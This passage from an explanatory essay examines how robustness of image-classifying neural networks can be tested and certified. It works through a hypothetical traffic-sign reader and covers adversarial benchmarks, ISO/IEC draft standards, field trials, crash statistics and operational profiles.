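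−(correct output − highest wrong output) / (highest output − third-highest output)

For raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0, with the first label correct, this is −1/2. Multiplying all the outputs by ten doesn't change it, so the attack can continue.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to networks from many research groups and publishes the results. It accepts only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Networks that break these rules tend to obstruct standard attacks without becoming much more robust, so testers have to design a separate attack for each. For example, a carmaker couldn't rely on AutoAttack's standard procedure to test a sign reader that adds random noise before classifying.

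Even within the rules, AutoAttack can miss failures. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by running the Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. They had become suspicious because the Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so has less information, was beating the attacks that use them. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the other three attacks.

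The model list in the RobustBench software, last updated in March 2025, ranks networks by their lowest robust accuracy in any known evaluation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaders by robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone and notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking has probably changed little since. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

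| Dataset | Distance and budget | Highest best-known robust accuracy | Same network on unaltered images | Highest by AutoAttack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 62.12% |

ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ are the two distance measures. All four figures in the last column are for networks modified with a technique called MeanSparse after training. In the RobustBench list, the same four networks score 2.2 to 3.2 points lower and lose first place. The list doesn't explain the difference, but somebody probably found a stronger attack. A standard procedure makes results comparable, but developers can also fit their networks too closely to it.

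None of these networks comes close to meeting the carmaker's limit. The best CIFAR-10 network still fails on 26% of images under attacks with a budget of 8/255, and on 6% without an attack. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 networks for that budget were also, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points. About half of Bunzel's comparisons had to use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but even a much smaller loss of accuracy would raise a sign reader's error rate above 1% on ordinary roads.

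### What the draft of Part 3 asks for

The ISO/IEC draft covers all this in a two-sentence subclause, "Measuring adversarial robustness". According to the draft, a tester can compute the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". If the tester counts all inputs, this rate is 100% minus the measured robust accuracy, so the metric matches research practice.

The draft leaves the tester to choose the distance measure, the budget, the number of steps and restarts, and how much the attacker knows. Network B in the ten-image example has a misclassification rate of 0% at 4/255 and 90% at 8/255, and reporting either figure would satisfy the subclause. The draft names FGSM, PGD and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" as methods. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network's internal parts compute. It could help a tester find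 weak points, but trace variation analysis isn't a well-known attack, and the draft gives no reference for it.

FGSM is a poor choice as the only test because it takes a single step and misses failures that PGD finds. But a carmaker that wants a low misclassification rate has an incentive to use nothing else. Readers can recognise an inadequate random-sampling test by its small sample size, whereas a weak attack on 10,000 images produces a figure that looks precise but can be far too favourable.

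The draft also mentions adversarial testing as an example of assessment by performance drops. The threshold in that assessment limits only the drop, so the carmaker can still make the attack as weak as it likes. Adversarial testing is also an odd example, because ISO/IEC recommend performance drops mainly for out-of-domain conditions and treat adversarial robustness as in-domain.

SC 42 may still add a minimum attack strength before publication. Until then, a carmaker that wants other laboratories to be able to check its result could go beyond the draft by reporting the distance measure and budget, running AutoAttack or something at least as strong, counting an image as failed if any attack succeeds on it, and releasing the failing images.

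### Are tiny pixel changes realistic?

Many engineers find the exercise artificial. An attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network to shift thousands of colour values by a few steps each, and could use that access to replace the picture instead. An attacker without it could steal the sign, turn it round or paint a different number on it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument at length in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and found few practical settings in which an attacker would be restricted to changes that nobody can see.

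The objection is weaker where an attacker supplies the file directly, for example by uploading an image that a content filter has to check. For the sign reader, the best reply comes from experiments with physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) computed where to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it as a 45 speed limit sign. The classifier did so in every image taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers were easy to see but looked like ordinary vandalism, so drivers would still have recognised a valid stop sign, which they could not do if the sign had been stolen.

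Croce and colleagues make a more modest case for testing with small pixel changes. They treat resistance to these changes as necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledge that a good score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in real use. For the carmaker, a low robust accuracy at 2/255 shows that the network depends on details no driver would notice, which is worth knowing even if nobody tampers with the camera's data. That accuracy figure doesn't measure how often cars will misread signs.

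A carmaker can also use an attack to search over physical conditions instead of pixel values. The attack could vary the position of two stickers, or the density of fog and the angle of the sun, and look for the combination that most degrades the network's performance. RobustBench has no leaderboard for such threat models, so the carmaker would have to show itself that its search was strong enough.

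## The case for field trials and comparison with real outcomes

Any search over sticker positions or fog densities, like any list of disturbances, covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Advocates of field trials argue that only real use reveals the others, such as the flicker of electronic signs.

A long enough trial can even give a rough estimate of how many future failures will have causes not yet seen. Suppose a winter of driving produces 200 misread signs, and engineers sort them by cause and find six causes that appear exactly once. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, developed Alan Turing's idea that the chance of the next observation being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of observations. Here that is 6/200, so about 3% of further misreadings would have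 causes that aren't on the list, as long as driving conditions stay similar.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, consider real-world validation necessary for both approving and improving automated vehicles. They propose starting in simulation, where dangerous scenarios can be tested without injuring anyone, then moving to real roads in stages, correcting both the simulator and the vehicle as they go.

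### How a field trial works

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines a field trial as a "trial of a new system in actual situations for which it is intended", possibly with a restricted group of users. According to a note, "situation" includes the process of use as well as the environment, so the trial also tests how people work with the system. The reference list in the GOST R edition includes trials of automated border control at Stansted airport, voice-activated home banking, a robot at a train station, and software that advises Irish wheat growers when to spray fungicide.

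For the sign reader, the carmaker could lend 20 cars to ordinary customers for a winter. At first the network would run in shadow mode, reading every sign without showing the driver the result or affecting how the car behaves. The car would store each image with the network's answer, the time and the place. Later the readings would appear on the dashboard, and interviewers would ask drivers whether they trusted the readings. Experts would review the odd cases. The trial has to last much longer than the number of readings suggests. If each car passes 100 signs a day, the trial collects 2,000 readings daily, which seems plenty for a 1% limit, but commuters pass the same signs every morning, and snow may fall in only three weeks of the winter.

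SC 42's comparison with clinical investigation plans is useful because field data can be analysed in many ways after the fact. The testing protocol in TR 24029-1 covers the rationale, objectives, design, proposed analysis, methodology, monitoring, conduct and record-keeping. Suppose the cars pass 10,000 signs. The software fails to cut out 300 of them, and the network misreads 58 of the other 9,700. The failure rate is 0.6% if the carmaker leaves out the 300 and 3.6% if it counts them as failures. The first figure describes the network alone, and the second describes the combined system that the driver relies on. Both are defensible, but the carmaker shouldn't choose between them after seeing the results.

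Even with a good protocol, another team may not get the same results. It can repeat the routes but not the weather, and its drivers and experts may judge differently. It can also run a new network on the stored images, which turns part of the trial into an ordinary statistical test, but this can't show how a driver would have reacted to a different reading.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

One of the studies in SC 42's reference list examined a Google neural network in use in Thai clinics. The network looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep Learning versus Human Graders for Classifying Diabetic Retinopathy Severity in a Nationwide Screening Program* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) had already tested it on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme. The network detected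 97% of cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, but raised slightly more false alarms.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they couldn't darken, and the system rejected images it judged too poor to grade. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Staff then had to retake the photograph or refer the patient to a specialist, sometimes when the nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye. On a day when one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours, staff screened about 100 patients instead of 200.

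The earlier test left out ungradable photographs, so its 25,326 images couldn't have revealed the rejections that later held up the clinics.

The system was accurate in use. *Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system gave its result during the visit, and retina specialists checked the images afterwards. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases (95% interval 87.1% to 95.0%), and the specialists detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The 97% in the earlier study was for a milder stage of the disease, so the lower figure here doesn't show a decline. Interviews and observation revealed the lighting problem, but measuring accuracy required a conventional trial with a reference diagnosis,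 which supports SC 42's advice to combine methods.

### A posteriori testing

In a posteriori testing, the assessor judges outputs after the system has produced them. Judging by the order of GOST R's reference list, SC 42 cites several works on machine translation around this point. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so bilingual assessors grade the system's translation. Other systems make predictions that can be compared with what later happens. For example, a hospital can check a predicted relapse against the patient's record a year later.

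The sign reader has several sources of later truth. The camera sees each sign again from much closer, where it is easier to read. The road authority has a register of speed limits, and drivers can press a button when the display is wrong. Each source misses some errors, but two of them together allow an estimate of the total. Suppose drivers report 40 misreadings in 10,000, the register reveals 60, and 30 errors are in both sets. Drivers caught 30 of the 60 that the register revealed, or half. If they catch half of all errors, the total is

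40 × 60 / 30 = 80

and the failure rate is 0.8%, twice what the drivers' reports alone would suggest. Biologists estimate fish stocks in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marks in the next.

The estimate assumes that the two sources miss errors independently. At roadworks, however, the register may lack a temporary limit and the driver may be too busy to notice the wrong display, so the true number of errors is probably higher than the estimate. The carmaker will also miss errors if it reviews only the frames on which the network's confidence was low. The most dangerous errors are those made with high confidence, and a reviewer will find them only by also checking a random sample of the remaining frames.

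### Benchmarks on withheld data

Benchmarking compares several systems on the same task. It is more convincing when an independent body runs the test and withholds the data, because developers then can't train on the answers or hide a bad result.

In the face recognition evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on images the developers never see. For the 2018 report on identification, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 127 algorithms on a collection of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. The most accurate algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% for the best in 2014.

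During the COVID-19 pandemic, face recognition systems had to identify people wearing masks. In *Face Recognition Accuracy with Masks Using Pre-COVID-19 Algorithms* (2020), Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka added digital masks to photographs and tested 89 algorithms submitted before the pandemic. The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with them. Many algorithms that were otherwise competent failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. Withholding the test photographs from developers had kept the earlier comparison fair, but those photographs were taken before 2020 and didn't include masks. Researchers could measure the effect of masks in the laboratory once real use had revealed the need to test for it.

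*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a benchmark competition on German traffic signs whose organisers held back the test images until the final. The best entry, a committee of neural networks, read 99.46% of 12,630 images correctly, compared with an average of 98.84% for people. Its failure rate of 0.54% would satisfy the carmaker. But the images came from about ten hours of daytime driving, so the result doesn't cover night or much winter weather. The test labels have also been public for years, so a new network's score on them is weaker evidence.

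Rankings should be read with some caution even when the data are secret. *Why Rankings of Biomedical Image Analysis Competitions Should Be Interpreted with Care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) examined 150 competitions in medical image analysis and found that the order of the entries often depended on the test data, the scoring method and the experts who supplied the labels. SC 42 has written a separate ISO/IEC technical report on benchmarks, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, which entered the publication stage in February 2026.

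### Why 275 million miles

Field trials are good at finding common problems that nobody expected. They are much worse at demonstrating that a rare harm is rare enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out the distances for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile, the chance that it covers m miles without a death is

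e^(−λm)

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate below λ = 1.09 per 100 million miles, a trial with no deaths must cover m = 3.0 / λ, or about 275 million miles. This is the rule of three applied to distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one person dies during the trial, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

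A fleet that halves the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To show with reasonable reliability that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would have to drive about 11 billion miles. Less serious events need far less driving because they are more common:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to match it | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
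|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't settle the question before such cars go on sale, and that developers and regulators also need other evidence.

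### What driving data now allow

Commercial robotaxis have since covered distances that no test fleet could. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) at Waymo compared crash rates for the company's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with those for human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from mandatory reports to the federal road safety agency and matched the human figures to the same cities and types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, airbag deployment and suspected serious injuries. For collisions with other vehicles at junctions, their injury crash rate was 96% lower, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%.

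Insurance claims, another outcome known later, show a similar result. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, counted two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national average, human drivers would be expected to cause 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence. The expected number rises only to 1.4 for the 127 million miles Waymo had reported by September 2025. The data directly support the claim that these cars injure fewer people, but the claim that they also kill fewer assumes that deaths fall along with serious injuries. That assumption is plausible, but a rare kind of failure could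 make it false.

The mileage also combines many versions of the software. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. On a strict reading, every update would reset the mileage to zero. A regulator might reasonably give some credit for miles driven on earlier versions, but how much is a matter of judgement.

Crash figures describe whole vehicles, not the sign reader alone. A car that also uses a map and keeps pace with the traffic may misread 3% of signs without any effect on its crash rate. The carmaker can tell whether the sign reader meets its 1% limit only by comparing its readings with the actual signs.

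### Checks after launch

The draft of Part 3 extends the comparison with real outcomes throughout the product's life. Its clause "Operation and monitoring", which applies to networks whose weights stay fixed, requires an organisation to regularly collect a dataset representative of actual use. The organisation then has to verify the network against the same thresholds as before launch, so a carmaker can't relax its limit to 2% once the cars are on the road. The risk assessment determines how often this happens, and ISO/IEC's only guidance is that high-risk applications need more frequent checks.

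In a large fleet, a delay in detecting a problem can lead to many errors. If 10,000 cars together pass a million signs a day and a new type of sign raises the failure rate from 0.3% to 2%, the fleet will misread 17,000 more signs a day. With quarterly checks, this could continue for three months.

Frequent checks cause false alarms, however. Suppose the carmaker draws 1,000 random readings a month and requires a measured failure rate below 0.5%, which allows up to four failures. A network with a steady true rate of 0.3% breaks that limit in 18% of months, and has a 91% chance of doing so at least once a year. Factories address this by accumulating evidence over time, a method Page introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). Each month the carmaker adds the number of failures minus 5.8 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if it exceeds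 5. (The value 5.8 suits distinguishing three expected failures a month from ten.) At a true rate of 0.3%, an alarm is very unlikely in any given month. If the rate rises to 1%, the alarm comes within two months about 80% of the time. The carmaker would still have to report the comparison with its original threshold, but would have a better basis for deciding when to act.

The monthly readings have to be a random sample. Cars often upload only the frames on which a driver intervened or the network's confidence was low. These frames help engineers find new problems but aren't representative.

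If a network keeps learning in use, the organisation has to test each update on the old and new data, and keep the results. A sign reader that adapts to snowy roads might otherwise get worse at reading signs in summer without anyone noticing. If the life cycle includes a formal re-evaluation, the organisation must repeat the original validation and the checks made during operation, and document how the network and its domain have changed. But the clause on monitoring doesn't require the organisation to repair or withdraw a network that misses its threshold.

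## Can the test distribution be stated and trusted?

The statistician's upper bound applies to the mixture of roads, seasons and weather that produced the test images. If the cars later meet a different mixture, the arithmetic is still correct, but the bound may not hold for them. Critics of statistical testing doubt that anybody can know the real mixture well enough. The same doubt applies to estimates of very small failure probabilities, because they also start from a distribution that the tester chose.

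### Domain of use and operational profile

The limits set by the sign reader's domain of use might include rain, fog down to a visibility of 50 metres, and signs up to 60 metres away, but they do not specify how often a car meets any of these conditions. An operational profile, a term from software engineering, provides that information. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines the profile as a quantitative characterisation of how people will use a system.

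Musa worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where engineers could count calls. For Fone Follower, a call-forwarding product, Musa (1999) gives an operational profile, which lists the product's operations with probabilities that add up to 1. Answered voice calls without a pager have a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15. A sign reader has only one operation, reading a sign, so its profile has to cover the conditions in which the picture is taken.

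Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, splits a profile into configuration and usage, which makes it easier to build. The carmaker knows the configurations (camera model, type of windscreen, country of sale) from its own records, but has to measure the usage, meaning the roads, hours and weather in which customers drive.

Suppose the network fails on 0.1% of signs in clear weather, 1% in rain and 20% in fog. The overall failure rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each condition is:

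p = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + w₃·p₃

| | Failure rate | Share, first profile | Contribution | Share, second profile | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 86% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 9% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 5% | 1.00% |
| Overall | | | 0.38% | | 1.18% |

The same network, in the same domain of use, meets the 1% limit under the first profile and exceeds it under the second. A confidence bound does not protect against this. A random sample of 10,000 signs from the first profile would produce about 38 failures and an upper bound of 0.50%, less than half the failure rate under the second. A larger sample would only bring the bound closer to 0.38%.

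*Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (Musa, 1994) examines the effect of a wrong profile for conventional software. In the weather example, the effect is proportional to the difference in failure rates between conditions. Moving 4% of all signs from clear weather to fog, where the failure rate is 19.9 percentage points higher, raises the overall rate by 0.04 × 19.9 = 0.8 percentage points. If the network instead failed on 0.3% of signs in clear weather, 0.4% in rain and 0.5% in fog, the same shift would raise its overall rate only from 0.31% to 0.32%.

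### What a statistical claim has to state

"The network fails on at most 1% of signs" is too vague to check. A reader needs at least six further statements, which for the sign reader could look like this:

| Assumption | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Population | every speed-limit sign that customers' cars pass in Germany | the tester counts only the signs that the software managed to cut out |
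| Sampling method | 10,000 passes, drawn at random from the logs of 2,000 cars | volunteers have newer cars and cleaner windscreens |
| Independence | one frame per pass, and no sign twice | 20 frames of one sign count as 20 tests |
| Labelling | two people label each image without seeing the network's answer | if 0.3% of labels are wrong, a perfect network appears to fail on 0.3% |
| Time period | October to the following September | a summer test contains no snow |
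| Subgroup weights | 90% clear, 9% rain, 1% fog | the tester picks a mixture that suits the network |

Independence is the easiest of these to get wrong with video, and the damage follows from a short derivation. Let each frame's outcome have variance σ², and let any two frames of the same sign have correlation ρ. The number of failures in m frames of one sign then has variance

m·σ² + m(m − 1)·ρσ²

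because there are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances to add up. With independent frames, only the first term would remain. The ratio between the two is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For K signs with m frames each,

effective sample size = K·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

and however large m gets, this never exceeds K/ρ. With 50 signs and a correlation of 0.5, five frames per sign are equivalent to 83 independent images, and a thousand frames to just under 100. A faster camera is therefore almost useless. To reach the 299 images that a failure-free test of the 1% limit needs, the tester would have to film 157 different signs at 20 frames each.

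Weather causes the same problem on a larger scale. If all the foggy images in a test come from two mornings, the 20% failure rate in fog is based on closer to two independent observations than a hundred, because all the signs from each morning were photographed in the same fog.

### Do the standards ask for probabilities?

In TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC (2021) describes a suitable dataset as one that "spans the distribution and the input conditions of interest". A dataset can span a distribution without matching it. A test set with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy images spans all three conditions, and the sign reader would fail on 7% of it. ISO/IEC also concedes that no general method exists for assessing whether a dataset is relevant, and that the assessment often relies on human judgment.

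TR 24029-1 mentions aids for checking a test set, such as indicators based on intermediate representations, which are the values a network computes on the way to its answer. A tester could compare the values for the test images with those for unlabelled frames from the road. If many road frames produce values unlike any from the test images, the test set probably lacks something, although the comparison doesn't show what. TR 24029-1 leaves the details of data sourcing to other documents.

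The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 has firmer wording. It requires an organisation to define and document the intended domain of use with its relevant attributes, and to describe its data "using its appropriate characteristics". Verification has to cover the domain as far as possible, with datasets that are complete and representative of it. The draft mentions an "expected distribution" only as one example of an attribute for describing data, alongside nominal ranges and data formats.

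So neither document requires a carmaker to write down how probable each condition is. The draft requires data that is representative of a domain, but the domain is a set of limits and has no proportions for a sample to reproduce. A carmaker could document that its domain includes fog and make 1% of its test images foggy without explaining why it chose 1%.

The drafters were aware of the problem. In one of their examples, a speech recogniser is intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers, and its observed performance changes when 80% of the speakers are male. ISO/IEC calls this a robustness concern. As in the weather calculation, the result depends on the mix of cases. One added sentence would turn the example into a requirement by obliging organisations to state the expected share of each subgroup and the evidence for it.

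### Why critics doubt the profile

Some critics think such a sentence would require the impossible. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on robustness under the European AI Act, describe deployment environments as typically dynamic, only partly observable, and subject to noise or user interaction. Such environments can introduce uncertainty that is difficult to anticipate or quantify. A carmaker may know last year's fog conditions, but not next year's road sign designs or where it will sell the car in three years.

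Testers may also make assumptions about use without noticing. Ullrich and colleagues point out that assumptions about the permitted field of application are built into the test data. If 100 of the 10,000 test images are foggy, the failure rate depends on that 1% share, even if nobody at the carmaker decided that 1% of signs stand in fog. Ullrich and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know how a shift between datasets will affect safety in particular.

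Defenders of statistical testing can reply that a careful team would notice a serious mismatch, and the best evidence on that point comes from a very careful team.

### The ImageNet retest

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to draw a second sample from the distribution behind ImageNet's validation photographs. They took new pictures from Flickr, a source the original team had used, chose ones uploaded in a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. They then tested a broad range of existing networks on the resulting 10,000 images.

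Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The network that had scored highest on the original photographs dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, far more than the sampling error of about one point. Recht and colleagues did the same for CIFAR-10, where the best network's failure rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Those rates are closer to the range that matters to the carmaker.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in failure rates into three parts. Let L_S be the failure rate on the old test set and L_D the rate on the distribution behind it, with L_S′ and L_D′ for the new set and its distribution:

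L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The last bracket is random variation in which new images were drawn, and with 10,000 images it is far too small to explain the drop. The first bracket is the effect of developers tuning their networks to the old test set for years. If that were the main cause, newer networks should have lost more accuracy, since their developers had the most time to tune. But each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, so the more accurate networks lost less. A loss from tuning that was equal for all networks would also fit this pattern, but Recht and colleagues consider the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, to be the leading explanation.

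They could even produce such differences on purpose. About ten paid annotators had looked at each candidate picture and marked whether it showed the category in question. From the same pool, Recht and colleagues built three test sets that differed in how readily annotators had accepted the images:

| Selection rule | Average share of annotators who accepted the image | Average change in accuracy |
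|---|---|---|
| Match the acceptance rates of the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the most widely accepted images | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels. Each set could plausibly be considered a fair sample of Flickr photographs, but accuracy varies by 14 points depending on which one is used.

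*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Ten annotators give only a rough measure of how clear an image is, and the Flickr pool probably contained more confusing pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture that eight of ten annotators accepted was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a confusing one accepted by chance. With 40 annotators per image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remain unexplained.

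The networks were therefore largely not at fault, and they handled new images better than it first seemed. But test distributions remain hard to trust, because a team that tried to copy one, with access to the original source and instructions, produced a harder one and could not detect the difference in its own measurements.

The size of the drop shouldn't be applied to road signs, because many ImageNet categories have no exact definition, whereas a sign that shows 80 has one correct answer. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so a slightly wrong distribution may be good enough for choosing between two sign readers, but it may not be good enough for checking one of them against a fixed limit of 1%.

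### A model that weights robustness by use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, put the profile into the calculation itself. They define the failure rate λ as

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile, written as a probability density over all possible inputs. Nobody can evaluate this integral directly, so they break it into small pieces:

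1. Measure the smallest distance between known inputs with different correct labels, and divide the input space into cells smaller than that. Each cell should then contain only one correct label.
2. Estimate how probable each cell is in use. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps.
3. Give each cell its correct label. If the cell contains labelled data, their label applies. If it is empty, the network's own majority answer within the cell decides. If it contains conflicting labels, the whole cell counts as a failure.
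4. Draw random inputs within each cell and estimate the share λᵢ that the network gets wrong. In cells where failures are rare, the multi-level splitting of Webb and colleagues can replace plain sampling.
5. Multiply each λᵢ by the probability Opᵢ of its cell and add up the results.

The last step gives

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

which is the weather calculation with thousands of cells in place of three conditions. The variances of the individual estimates lead to an upper confidence bound on λ.

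The main demonstration uses data from a Siemens Mobility challenge, in which each point in a square belongs to one of two classes. With 62,500 cells, the estimated failure rate was 0.49%. A plain average over cells gave 0.30%, because the network's mistakes lay near the border between the classes, where inputs were also most common. A profile should supply this kind of correction.

Other figures in the demonstration are harder to accept. The network's ordinary test error was 1.8%, almost four times the model's estimate. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the profile, in which case the test error and the model estimate the same λ. Yet they regard the lower figure as a sign that the network is robust. Part of the gap may come from step 3, which counts the network's answer as correct when it misclassifies an entire empty cell.

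The upper bound, at 97.5% confidence, was 0.0008 percentage points above the estimate. The bound assumes that errors in different cells are independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify in practice. If the estimated profile put 10% too little probability on the error-prone cells, the estimate would be about 10% too low, an error about 60 times that margin.

Real images are much harder to divide into cells. Splitting the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph in two produces about 10⁹²⁵ cells. For handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most probable cells. Their estimates were 3.7% for the digits and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. They gave no variances or bounds for these estimates. At 6.7 seconds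 per cell, the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 took about 43 hours of computation.

The paper suggests covering the cells that make up 99% of use and counting all the others as failures. That is safe, but it adds a full percentage point to the failure rate, which is the carmaker's entire allowance. The discussion ends with a list of unsolved problems, including how to build an accurate profile for inputs with many dimensions, how to label new cases correctly, and how natural variation is distributed around a given image. For now, the model is more useful for listing what a tester would need to know than for certifying a sign reader.

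In a companion paper, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, use the profile to direct the search for bugs. They argue that a team which ignores it will probably spend its budget on failures that users hardly ever meet. (An opponent who chooses the inputs is under no obligation to follow the profile.)

### How to settle the question for one network

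The carmaker only needs to know how often each of the few conditions occurs across which the network's failure rates differ widely, not the probability of every possible image. It can measure this because cars record time, place, wiper speed and the use of fog lamps. As Zhao and colleagues note, data for estimating a profile need no labels, so data from millions of ordinary journeys will do.

Before looking at the records, the carmaker can work out how much fog would change the verdict. With the failure rates from the weather example and rain fixed at 9%, the overall failure rate reaches 1% when fog accounts for 4.1% of signs. Suppose the records then put fog at 1.3% over the whole fleet and year, and at 4.8% in one river valley in November. Reweighting the test results gives a failure rate of 0.44% for the fleet and 1.14% for the valley. The statistician is therefore right about the fleet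 and the road engineer about the valley, but they still disagree about which population the 1% limit was meant for.

The failure rate in fog is an estimate. If it comes from 20 failures in 100 independent images, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28%, which would lower the tipping point from 4.1% fog to 3.0%. With 200 failures in 1,000 foggy images, the tipping point would be 3.7%. It is therefore worth collecting a much larger share of foggy images than occurs in traffic and correcting the proportions afterwards.

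Reweighting works only if the fog on the road resembles the fog in the test. If the test images show thin fog and the valley has dense fog, the estimated failure rate can be far too low even when the share of fog is exactly right. A condition with no test images has no measured failure rate to weight, so it is safest to assume the system always fails there. At the fleet's failure rate of 0.44%, the carmaker can do this and still meet the limit as long as untested conditions make up no more than about 0.56% of signs. In this case, the carmaker only has to show that unlisted conditions are rare and keep checking after launch that they stay rare. It doesn't have to list every condition, which critics are probably right to say nobody can do.

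An industry could also agree on a profile. Tamponi and colleagues want domain-specific standards to supplement general ones like the 24029 series. A standard for road vehicles could fix the shares of rain, fog and darkness, much as official fuel consumption tests fix a driving cycle. That would make results for different sign readers comparable and stop manufacturers from choosing a mixture that favors their own system. However, the agreed shares may not match the conditions a particular driver meets, just as the official driving cycle may not match how that person drives.

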